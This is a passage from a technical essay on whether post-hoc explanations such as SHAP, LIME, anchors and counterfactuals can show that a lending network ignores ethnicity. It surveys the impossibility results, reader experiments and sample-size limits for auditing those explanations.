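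*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends leave-one-covariate-out importance, which comes with confidence intervals that need no assumption about the distribution of the data. Amoukou and Brunel define this importance as the loss of predictive accuracy when the best model without an input replaces the best model with it. They apply it within regions where the inputs matter in similar ways, which reduces the averaging of unlike cases. But a model refitted without ethnicity can recover much of the same information from postcode, so the measured importance may be close to zero even if the network that refused the applicant uses ethnicity heavily.

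Balagopalan and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps between groups by fitting LIME's surrogates twice, giving extra weight the second time to the copies that the first fit got wrong. For neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. It made no difference on the re-offending data.

The remedies therefore help with some routes much more than others:

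| How the criterion drops out | What helps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Errors gather in one group | Reporting fidelity for that group separately | Whether anyone knows which neighbours belong to it |
| Only the top few factors survive | Publishing all the coefficients | Effects that cancel or have no name |
| The width or the bins cancel a coefficient | Refitting at several widths and with different bins | Effects that average out at every setting tried |
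| Opposite effects average out | A surrogate that allows interactions, such as a tree | Interactions that affect too few neighbours to improve the fit |
| A correlated input takes the credit | Offering the surrogate both inputs and varying them separately | How the network treats realistic files, if many of the copies are impossible |
| The criterion has no name | Nothing in the sampling or the repetition | The whole question, until somebody obtains data on the criterion |

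Reporting fidelity by group takes the least effort of these, but it needs enough members of the group. Suppose the bank draws 40 minority neighbours at random, and the explanation agrees with the network on all of them. With 95% confidence, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 7%, because at that rate the bank would see 40 agreements in a row one time in twenty. To lower that limit to 1%, the bank would need about 300 minority neighbours with no disagreements. Since the minority makes up 4% of the neighbourhood, the bank would have to draw about 7,500 neighbours in all or deliberately sample more of the minority.

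## What a small or zero attribution proves

The bank could respond by replacing the two-factor letter and publishing exact SHAP values for all the network's inputs. Suppose ethnicity is one of those inputs, and its SHAP value is zero for the applicant and for every other customer the bank has ever had. These zeros would not prove that the network ignores ethnicity, as an example with only two inputs shows.

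### A zero for every real applicant

Take a network whose only inputs are ethnicity and postcode, each with the value 0 or 1. In the real data the two always coincide. Half of the applicants are at (0,0) and half are at (1,1), with ethnicity written first. The network gives these risk scores, which are not probabilities and can exceed 1:

| | Postcode 0 | Postcode 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
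| Ethnicity 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The applicant is at (1,1) and scores 1. Because interventional SHAP mixes the applicant's entries with other people's, it also queries the two combinations that no real person has. With nothing fixed, with ethnicity fixed, with postcode fixed and with both fixed, the average scores are

$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac{0+1}{2}=0.5,\qquad v(\text{eth})=\tfrac{0.5+1}{2}=0.75,\qquad v(\text{post})=\tfrac{1.5+1}{2}=1.25,\qquad v(\text{both})=1.$$

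Fixing ethnicity first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it after postcode lowers the average by 0.25:

$$\Phi_{\text{eth}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.75-0.5)+(1-1.25)\bigr]=0.$$

Postcode gets 0.5, which is the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average. For people at (0,0) the four averages are 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the two contributions of ethnicity again cancel. In the earlier example of ethnicity and housing status, opposite contributions cancelled for one person, but here they cancel for everybody, so ethnicity would still get zero if we looked at more applicants.

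Yet the network does use ethnicity. Changing ethnicity alone moves the score from 1 to 1.5 at (1,1) and from 0 to 0.5 at (0,0). If the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.4, the second change turns an approval into a refusal.

Ethnicity's effect could also be much larger while its SHAP values stayed at zero. If $f(1,0)=b$ and $f(0,1)=1+b$, changing ethnicity alone changes the score by $b$, but ethnicity's SHAP value is zero for every real applicant, whatever $b$ is. When $b=0$, the network doesn't use ethnicity and just outputs the postcode. A network that doesn't use ethnicity therefore gives every real applicant the same score and explanation as one that depends on it heavily.

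The bank can reply that nobody has the combinations (0,1) and (1,0), so the network's scores for them never affected anyone. This reply has some merit, because a rule that used only postcode would reproduce every real decision in the example. But postcode would then be a perfect stand-in for ethnicity, which makes this a weak defence, and the next applicant may be the first to have one of the missing combinations. At (0,1), ethnicity's SHAP value is not zero. The averages there are 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, which gives ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

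### Looking beyond the real data

A result by Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, depends on the nonzero value at a combination that no real person has. They examined the common scientific practice of averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over the data and discarding the features with small averages. They count a feature as safe to discard over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features get the same output.

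By that standard, ethnicity is safe to discard over the real data in the example above, because postcode determines it. But this excuse doesn't apply to their own counterexample, in which the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. Feature 1's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, even though the function varies with Feature 1 among real data points that have the same value of Feature 2.

To find such functions, the researchers divided the plane into a grid and treated the function's value in each cell as an unknown. SHAP values are linear in those unknowns, so a linear program can maximize the difference in output between two inputs that differ only in Feature 1, while keeping Feature 1's SHAP value at zero in every cell that contains data. This is possible because SHAP also uses the function's values in the cells without data, which the program can adjust. The method found a counterexample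 on a grid as small as three by three, with data in four of the nine cells.

When they also required zeros in the empty cells, the program found no counterexample, and they prove that none exists. They define the extended support as the set of all combinations of values that each occur somewhere in the data, whether or not they occur together. In the two-feature example, this set is all four combinations. By their theorem, a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on that feature anywhere in that set.

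This result can support an exclusion claim. If a bank established that ethnicity's attribution was zero throughout the extended support, it would have proved that ethnicity has no direct effect on the score for any combination of values found among its customers. It would not have ruled out proxies, since a network that copies the postcode would also give ethnicity zero attribution. And with twenty inputs the extended support is enormous, so checking every point would be no easier than changing the ethnicity entry at every point and comparing the scores.

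Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore offer a practical version. They shuffle each column of the data table independently, so that every row mixes entries from different people. They then compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using the shuffled table as the population too, and average the absolute values. In the example, shuffling a large table makes the four combinations about equally common. Ethnicity's SHAP value becomes −0.125 at (0,0) and (1,1) and +0.125 at the other two points, so the average absolute value is 0.125 and the dependence is visible.

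A small average is weaker evidence than a zero. For a function with outputs between 0 and 1 and $d$ inputs, they prove that if the average on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

$$\int (f-g)^2\,d\mu^*<d^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu^*$ is the shuffled distribution. With twenty inputs, $d^2$ is 400. A constant prediction of 0.5 already has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the guarantee has no content unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25/400, or about a sixteenth of a percentage point. To bring the mean squared difference below 0.01, the average would have to be at most 0.0025 percentage points. Even that leaves room for the effect in the earlier $R^2$ example, 50 points of extra risk for 4% of the people, which costs only 0.0096 to leave out.

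Averages also hide large effects on small groups because few people have large attributions. Suppose belonging to the minority adds those 50 points regardless of the other inputs. SHAP then gives each member of the minority 48 points for ethnicity and everyone else −2, so the average absolute value is 3.84 points. Ethnicity could easily rank below a dozen harmless inputs. A majority customer who sees −2 might also conclude that ethnicity hardly matters, although changing it to the minority's would add 50 points to that customer's score.

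The same paper proves a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the usual way of estimating SHAP values, with an extra term for the difference between its output on a finite sample and its output with unlimited data. The proof does not require KernelSHAP to approximate the true SHAP values well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer this as a way to repair an existing practice without changing the software, and don't recommend it as the best way to eliminate features. It can't help a bank whose data has no ethnicity column to shuffle.

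Another approach, conditional SHAP, avoids impossible combinations by averaging only over people who share the fixed values. In the example, it gives ethnicity and postcode 0.25 each at (1,1), so ethnicity's attribution is no longer zero. But it also gives ethnicity 0.25 when the network only copies the postcode. When two inputs always coincide, conditional SHAP depends only on the scores of real people, so it cannot distinguish a network that uses ethnicity from one that uses postcode alone.

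### What an explanation lets a reader rule out

The two-feature example raises a more general question, namely which networks a reader can rule out after seeing an explanation. Günther and colleagues answer it for several kinds of explanation, in a theory that they revised in November 2026. They start from a class $\mathcal F$ of functions, which represents what the reader already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. Learning the output for a case $x_0$ narrows the class, and the explanation $\mathcal E$ may narrow it again:

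$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function that the prediction left possible. That is a low bar, so they define a higher one. Draw $n$ other people at random and consider all the ways in which functions in each class could score them. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it eliminates at least one of the combinations of scores that the prediction alone allowed:

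$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0,$$

where $S$ is the random sample and $|_S$ restricts each function to it.

A decision tree's output moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A reader who learns that the slope is zero at the applicant's file can rule out trees with a step exactly there, so the explanation is non-trivial. But it is not informative, because the remaining trees can still score any random sample of other people in all the ways that were possible before.

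The main results depend on whether the class limits the complexity of its functions. An explanation is "fully uninformative" if it fails to meet the definition of informative for every function in the class and almost every case, however large the sample is.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope in each input) | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
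| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and sums of one-input trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a limited rate of change, if the explanation also gives the counterfactual's score |
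| Strong counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

The negative proofs all start with any function that fits the applicant's score, keep its outputs for the $n$ sampled people, and alter it elsewhere until it produces the required explanation. For gradients, altering the function in a tiny region around the applicant is enough. SHAP values are harder to control because they depend on the function far from the applicant. But they depend only on the function's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one entry with the applicant's. If every input is continuous, a random sample almost surely contains nobody with exactly the applicant's income or utilisation, so the proof can change the function at inputs that share such an entry without changing its outputs for the sampled people.

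This argument does not carry over directly to a yes/no entry such as ethnicity, which the applicant shares with many others. Another result from Günther and colleagues comes closer. For functions that are constant on the cells of a grid, SHAP is informative if data can fall in any cell. But if there are two inputs and all the data lie on the diagonal, where the inputs are equal, SHAP becomes fully uninformative for such functions with an average of zero. This is because the function can take any values off the diagonal. The ethnicity and postcode example has the same structure and works for the same reason.

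Collecting more explanations does not overcome the negative results, which hold for any finite number of cases. For anchors, this assumes that the rules do not overlap. The theorem on the extended support is consistent with this because it requires a zero attribution at every point of that support. A finite set of zeros leaves gaps where a sufficiently flexible function can depend on ethnicity.

These results cover tabular data, not text or images, and the negative ones concern classes with no bound on complexity, whereas any particular bank's network has a fixed number of weights. They also concern only what a reader can rule out with certainty. An explanation that fails this test could still change the odds that a hidden criterion exists, as an omission can. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future research. The theory therefore shows that a reader with no guarantee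 about the network's complexity cannot treat SHAP values as proof. It does not show that they are worthless as clues about the networks banks actually train.

### What simplicity adds

The positive results suggest that a provider could make an explanation informative by adding a guarantee about the model's complexity. But Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for usefulness. The gap can be large for exclusion claims, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one combination of scores, whether or not that combination has anything to do with ethnicity.

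Suppose the bank guarantees that the score can change by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, and that changing the ethnicity entry moves a file one unit. The applicant scores 0.65 and the cut-off is 0.50, so the bank would refuse every file within 0.75 units of the applicant's. The file with the other ethnicity is one unit away and could score as low as 0.45, so the guarantee does not rule out that ethnicity affected the decision. With a limit of 0.1 per unit, that file would score at least 0.55, and changing ethnicity alone could not have reversed the refusal. This conclusion follows from the guarantee and the applicant's score, without any attribution. An explanation card, a disclosure that states the region in which an explanation holds, could include such a guarantee.

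A perfect anchor, meaning a rule with a precision of exactly 100%, gives more direct support. If the rule doesn't mention ethnicity, essentially every case that meets its conditions gets the same decision, whatever the applicant's ethnicity. But precision is measured only over cases that the data distribution produces, so it doesn't cover the applicant's file with the ethnicity changed if such files never occur. Sampling also cannot establish 100% precision. If 1,000 sampled cases all agree, the true rate of exceptions could still be about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An anchor with that many exceptions is not perfect, and for trees of unlimited depth, imperfect anchors are uninformative.

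### The same attribution for any local behaviour

An input's SHAP value can be zero even when the network's score depends on that input. Suppose a network's only input is the proportion of a postcode's residents who belong to the applicant's ethnic group, and the score equals that proportion. With a single input, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. If both scores are 0.5, the SHAP value is zero because the applicant's proportion is average, although any change in the proportion would still change the score by the same amount.

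Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorems apply to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, with the average taken over a chosen baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the case being explained.

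They show that, for any such method, one can choose any attribution for an input and any model behaviour as that input varies near the case, and a sufficiently rich class of models will contain a model with both. The construction fixes the behaviour near the case, then adjusts the function further away, where the baseline has some of its weight, until the attribution equals the chosen value.

It follows that no rule based on the attributions can reliably tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. Suppose an auditor wants to flag models that react to the proportion in the example and to clear models that do not. Sensitivity is the probability of flagging a model that reacts, and specificity is the probability of clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem gives

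$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule that flags every reactive model at least 90% of the time must therefore also flag some non-reactive model about 90% of the time. Flagging 90% of models at random, without using the attributions, would do equally well.

The assumptions determine which of the applicant's inputs the result covers. The input has to vary over an interval, and the baseline must include values outside the part of that interval that interests the auditor. The model class must include functions made of linear pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few values. That would cover many proxies for ethnicity, such as years at the current address or the ethnic composition of a district, but not a yes/no ethnicity entry.

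A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the worst case occurs in ordinary networks, so they also ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and sampled 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, recorded how much the output varied, and checked whether the size of the attribution predicted which features made the output vary most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

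Some researchers have drawn the conclusion these results rule out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

They also prove that for sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient always distinguishes a model that reacts from one that doesn't. This is compatible with the finding that gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions. The gradient accurately describes how the model responds very close to the applicant's values, but that range may be smaller than the difference between any two real people. The gradient is even less useful for a yes/no entry, because it describes the response to values such as 0.99, while real entries are only 0 or 1.

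### Relevant criteria with a value of zero

Shapley values guarantee that an input with no influence gets a zero, but none of their properties implies the converse, that an input with a zero has no influence. The belief that a zero excludes an input rests partly on confusing the two. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, record the converse as the usual interpretation: "a value of 0 indicates no contribution".

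*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) tests the converse using a definition of influence that does not depend on averages. An input is relevant to a case if its entry belongs to a set of entries that guarantees the output whatever the other entries are, and that would lose this guarantee if any entry were removed. By this definition, ethnicity is relevant in the earlier example of the applicant who falls under two separate rules for refusal, since either rule alone guarantees refusal.

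One of their examples has three yes/no inputs and the output $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(\neg x_1\wedge x_3)$. It translates easily into lending. Let $x_1$ mean that a person belongs to the minority, $x_2$ that the credit history is short and $x_3$ that utilisation is high. The network refuses minority applicants for a short history and majority applicants for high utilisation, so it applies a different rule to each group. The applicant belongs to the minority and has both a short history and high utilisation. If all eight combinations are equally common, the exact SHAP values are:

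| Input | SHAP value | Relevant to this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0 | Yes |
| Short history | 0.375 | Yes |
| High utilisation | 0.125 | Yes |

The bank could send the applicant the same letter, listing only high utilisation and short history, and support it with exact SHAP values. Changing the applicant's ethnicity would not expose the rule, because it refuses this applicant either way. But the rule also refuses a minority applicant with a short history and low utilisation, while accepting an otherwise identical majority applicant.

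The opposite error occurs in the same network. The network accepts a minority applicant with a long history and high utilisation. Utilisation is irrelevant to that decision because the network doesn't use it for minority applicants, but its SHAP value is still 0.125. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of inputs.

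One might hope that such zeros need yes/no outputs, or inputs that never vary independently. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, rule out both. They use two independent inputs, with all four combinations equally common, and a number $\alpha$ that can be as large as one likes:

| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 0 | $1-6\alpha$ | $1+2\alpha$ |
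| First input 1 | 1 | 1 |

A SHAP value of zero for one person does not show that the input has no effect. At (1,1), the first input's SHAP value is zero, although changing that input alone moves the output by $2\alpha$, and the second input's is $\alpha$, although changing it alone does not change the output. The theorem on the extended support still holds, because the first input's SHAP value is $2\alpha$ at (1,0) and $-2\alpha$ at (0,0).

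Létoffé and colleagues also show that the same failures occur in functions with a limited rate of change and in infinitely differentiable functions. Limiting a function's complexity can therefore make an explanation informative, as in the positive results of Günther and colleagues, but it doesn't necessarily make it safe to conclude that a feature with zero attribution played no part in the decision.

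A defender of Shapley values can answer that they were never meant to measure relevance. They give each input a share of the difference between a score and the average score, and a relevant input's fair share can be zero. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that a zero value cannot support the exclusion claim, which is about whether ethnicity made a difference or could have, not about its share of a total.

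In practice, a reader may not have the exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's values with the exact ones on 3,200 cases from six datasets with yes/no inputs. Both sets of values ranked the inputs in exactly the same order in 113 cases, or 3.5%.

Their definition of relevance would be a better basis for an exclusion claim, if one could compute it. The sets of entries behind it resemble anchors, but have a guarantee instead of an estimated precision. Efficient algorithms can decide whether an input is relevant in a decision tree, but for classifiers in general the problem is harder than the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The definition also treats every combination of values as possible, so ethnicity could count as relevant solely because of files that nobody could have.

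### Whether any method that queries the network can do better

All these results concern particular kinds of explanation. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make a broader claim, that post-hoc explanation methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". By procedural fairness they mean that a model evaluates people by the same criteria whatever their group. They formalise it as a condition on explanations. Among people with the same task-relevant features $X_{\text{rel}}$, the distribution of explanations must not depend on the protected attribute $A$:

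$$P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}},A=a)=P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}},A=b).$$

Their proposition states that for any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there are two models, one that meets this condition and one that violates it, for which the method produces the same distribution of explanations. The proof sketch starts with an unfair model and builds a second one that gives the same outputs on real cases but behaves like a fair model on the inputs an auditor submits. An explanation computed from the auditor's queries will then look fair, while the deployed model's decisions about people remain unfair.

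The sketch requires the model to behave differently on the auditor's queries than in deployment. It fails if the queries include the files on which the bank actually decides and the same network answers them. The definition is also a problem. Its condition applies to the explanations themselves, so two models that produce the same explanation for each person either both meet it or both violate it. The argument makes better sense as a warning that a manipulated audit can lead an auditor to misjudge the fairness of the deployed model.

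Popoola and Sheppard also give a causal argument that needs no manipulation. The condition compares explanations for the same person under two values of the protected attribute, but in real data each person has only one. They conclude that a method that uses only outputs could not certify fairness even with unlimited data, because the outputs do not contain the missing comparison.

If ethnicity is an input to the network, anyone with access can run a flip test by evaluating the applicant's file twice, changing only the ethnicity. If the network always gives the same answer for the same file, and is the same network that made the decision, the test measures the direct effect of ethnicity on that decision without any need for inference. It doesn't show what the applicant's income, address and credit history would have been had the applicant belonged to another ethnic group, which nobody can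 observe.

A flip test is itself post-hoc and needs only inputs and outputs, so Popoola and Sheppard's claim is too broad. Their claim is much stronger when applied to conclusions about a wider range of inputs. With continuous inputs, no finite number of queries can show that ethnicity never matters, because an unrestricted function could depend on it at points nobody queried. To rule that out, the bank would need a guarantee about the network's complexity or an analysis of its weights.

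The causal argument also holds when ethnicity is not an input, because the bank then has no ethnicity entry to change. The bank could change the postcode instead, but someone would have to decide which other entries should change with it, and they could not determine that from the network's outputs. The definition of fairness depends on a similar decision. It excludes the protected attribute and its proxies from the task-relevant features, so whoever applies it must first decide whether postcode is a legitimate sign of credit risk or a proxy for ethnicity.

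## Whether a reader or an outside auditor can detect the omission

The refused applicant has one letter and no access to the network. A consumer group might collect letters from thousands of applicants, and a regulator might obtain the right to submit test files to the network. These three have very different chances of discovering that the bank's explanations leave out ethnicity. The experimental results are mostly discouraging for people who only read explanations.

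### Experiments with readers

*Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun, 2025) tests whether explanations help people detect discrimination by an algorithm. According to a summary that Ustun (2025) shared, the explanations did not help, even though the researchers trained the participants and controlled their beliefs. Beliefs matter because someone who already expects lenders to discriminate may flag a model whatever its explanations contain.

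*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared bias through a protected feature with bias through a proxy in a study of 350 participants. Some judged a model that relied on the protected feature. Others judged one that relied on a proxy, and only some of these were told that the proxy correlated with the protected feature. Within each group, only some participants saw explanations. Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy. To recognize proxy bias from an explanation that lists "postcode", for example, a reader must also know which groups live where. Explanations also made people more likely to agree with both kinds of bias.

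Giving people more explanatory information can make them less likely to notice that a model is unfair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged a model that the researchers knew to be unfair. The two groups given the most explanatory information had the highest share of people who rated the model fair and the lowest share who correctly identified the unfairness. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people (42.9%) reported problems with race or gender. Only three participants, one in each group, showed even a partial understanding of which information drove the predictions. The group that received all the information was the most satisfied. The groups were small, and 12 of 28 is compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 60%, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

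An older experiment, *Explaining Models* (2019), gives some evidence on the other side. In it, 160 online workers each judged the fairness of six decisions, two of them from a set of cases that the model treated unequally. Local explanations exposed these case-by-case discrepancies better than global ones did. But the experiment compared styles of explanation, and its result is compatible with the later finding that people miss a bias when the feature behind it has an innocuous name.

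Detection also depends on what the reader or auditor already suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a signal unrelated to the task, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

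The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw either the predictions alone, as a control, or one of three kinds of explanation: an attribution map of the image, importance scores for named concepts, or a ranking of the most influential training images. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the model's reliance on the spurious signal. In the informed group, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible.

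An uninformed reader can miss the omission partly because they usually look at the wrong cases. If an image contains no tag, a model that relies on tags can produce much the same explanation as one that does not. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone testing a suspicion to use inputs that contain the suspected signal, and to compute the attributions for the output that the signal favours. For the bank, this means reading the explanations for refusing minority applicants. But attributions also indicated dependence on the signal in models that did not use it, so a suspicious-looking explanation does not prove that a model relies on the signal.

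Picking the explanation method with the best faithfulness score does not ensure that an auditor will detect the omission. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compared such scores with how well explanations identified racial bias in models that detect hate speech, and found no clear link. Some explanations had better faithfulness scores than others but were consistently worse at identifying the bias.

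### Pooling decisions and explanations

Applicants could pool their letters and check them against each other, without relying on anybody's judgement. If one letter implies that everyone with high utilisation and a short history is refused, but another member of the group has both and was approved, the letter is wrong about that person. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many people such a group would need.

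In their framework, a local explanation of a yes/no decision is a pair $(R_x,g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around the case $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier meant to imitate the network $f$ inside that region. An anchor fits this definition exactly, with a box as the region and a constant classifier. LIME and gradients fit it approximately, with a linear classifier near the case. SHAP does not fit, because SHAP values don't clearly specify a region or a classifier.

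The local loss is the share of real people in the region for whom the simple classifier gives the wrong decision:

$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

Here $E$ is the explanation method and $\mu$ is the distribution of applicants. The local loss is therefore the disagreement rate, measured on real applicants instead of artificial copies. To judge all of the bank's explanations together, the auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ and asks what share of applicants received an explanation with a local loss at least that high:

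$$L_\gamma(E,f)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[L(E,f,x)\ge\gamma\bigr].$$

The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanation is wrong for at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the people in its region. If $\gamma$ is 5% and the explainability loss is 10%, one applicant in ten received an explanation that is wrong for at least 5% of those people. An average of the local losses would not distinguish a few very bad explanations from many mediocre ones.

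The auditor receives $n$ randomly drawn applicants with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate the explainability loss. How hard this is depends mainly on the locality $\lambda$, the probability mass of the smallest region that any explanation uses. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the auditor's tolerance on the threshold, $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerance on the estimate and $\varepsilon$ the larger of the two. The lower bound states that for any auditor there are a network and a set of explanations for which the estimate falls outside the tolerances with probability at least one third whenever

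$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

with $c_0$ and $c_1$ constant. This holds for almost any distribution of applicants with at least one continuous input, and even if every explanation is as simple as an anchor. In the other direction, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor that succeeds with a sample of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2},$$

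ignoring logarithmic factors. It splits the applicants into two halves and uses the decisions in one half to check the explanations in the other. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so halving the smallest region about doubles the number of applicants needed.

### How many applicants fall inside a region

This dependence arises because an auditor can test an explanation only on people inside its region. On average, a region of mass $\lambda$ contains $n\lambda$ of $n$ random applicants. Suppose the consumer group collects 100,000 letters, the inputs are independent, and 4% of the applicants in each region belong to the minority. The last column uses the earlier calculation that an auditor needs about 300 agreements without an exception to put the disagreement rate below 1%.

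| Region | Mass | Expected among 100,000 | Of these, minority | Applicants needed to expect 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts two inputs, each to a quarter of the population | 1 in 16 | 6,250 | 250 | 4,800 |
| Restricts five inputs, each to a quarter | 1 in 1,024 | 98 | 4 | 307,200 |
| Restricts all twenty inputs, each to a half | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 315 million |

An anchor with two conditions is easy to check, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that anchors can be auditable for tables with few inputs. With five conditions, the group could still check the explanation on about 98 people. But only four of them would be minority applicants, and even if the explanation agreed with the network on all four, the true disagreement rate for the minority could be as high as 53%. For a region that keeps every input moderately close to the applicant's, there is only a 9% chance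 that the 100,000 people include anyone on whom to test the explanation.

Using larger regions does not always help. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier gives one output on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. The explanation for a case on the outer sphere is a linear classifier inside a ball. A large ball contains too much of the curved boundary for a linear classifier to imitate. They prove that the local loss is at least one sixth unless the region's mass is at most $3^{1-d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With twenty dimensions, that limit is less than one in a billion, so a sample of 100,000 people would be expected to contain fewer than 0.0001 people in the region.

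The example is artificial, and auditing may be easier with real loan data. An auditor can also combine weak evidence from many regions, so estimating the overall explainability loss need not take 300 people in each one. The lower bound limits how much this pooling can help, but its constants are small. With tolerances of 1% and the constant used in the proof, it rules out success with about 130 applicants for the last region in the table, and with about 84,000 for the smallest region in the spheres example. The impossibility result is therefore strongest for inputs with very many dimensions, such as images. For a bank with twenty inputs, its strength depends on how large the regions are. The applicant's letter does not state a region, so the group cannot decide which other applicants count as a test.

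Even passing this audit would not show that the network used no hidden criteria. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a low explainability loss necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. An explanation can fit closely and still omit a criterion that affects a small group.

### When the auditor chooses the queries

An auditor who can submit files to the network doesn't have to wait for suitable applicants, as the consumer group does, and could create as many test cases as needed within even a tiny region. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies this kind of auditor, who chooses each file and receives the model's decision and an explanation.

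The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature get different decisions. Such inputs are a responsive pair. The simplest method tests random pairs that differ only in that feature, and it needs no explanations. If at least 1% of all such pairs are responsive, 299 random pairs have at least a 95% chance of including one. If only 0.1% are, the auditor needs about 3,000. The method works for any model, including a neural network, but it requires many pairs when the criterion rarely affects the decision.

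Explanations can greatly reduce the work of detecting an omission if the model is simple. Suppose a linear classifier adds three times the applicant's utilisation to one times the minority share of the postcode, with the two on comparable scales, and refuses above a cut-off. The nearest file with the opposite decision (the counterfactual) lies in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so it changes utilisation and minority share in the ratio of three to one. If minority share had a weight of zero, the counterfactual would leave it unchanged. A single counterfactual therefore shows whether the feature has any weight, for this applicant and for everyone else.

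The one-query audit requires a linear model, ordinary straight-line distance and a counterfactual that is exactly the nearest, so it does not contradict the warning by Wachter and colleagues that an unchanged attribute proves nothing. Every input must also be free to change by any amount, which makes no sense for a yes/no ethnicity entry. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that adds up the separate changes, so for a linear model the nearest counterfactual usually changes only the most effective input. A letter based on that distance would mention utilisation alone, and the audit would wrongly clear the postcode feature. An applicant would probably still prefer the short counterfactual, because the one most useful to an auditor is long and hard to act on.

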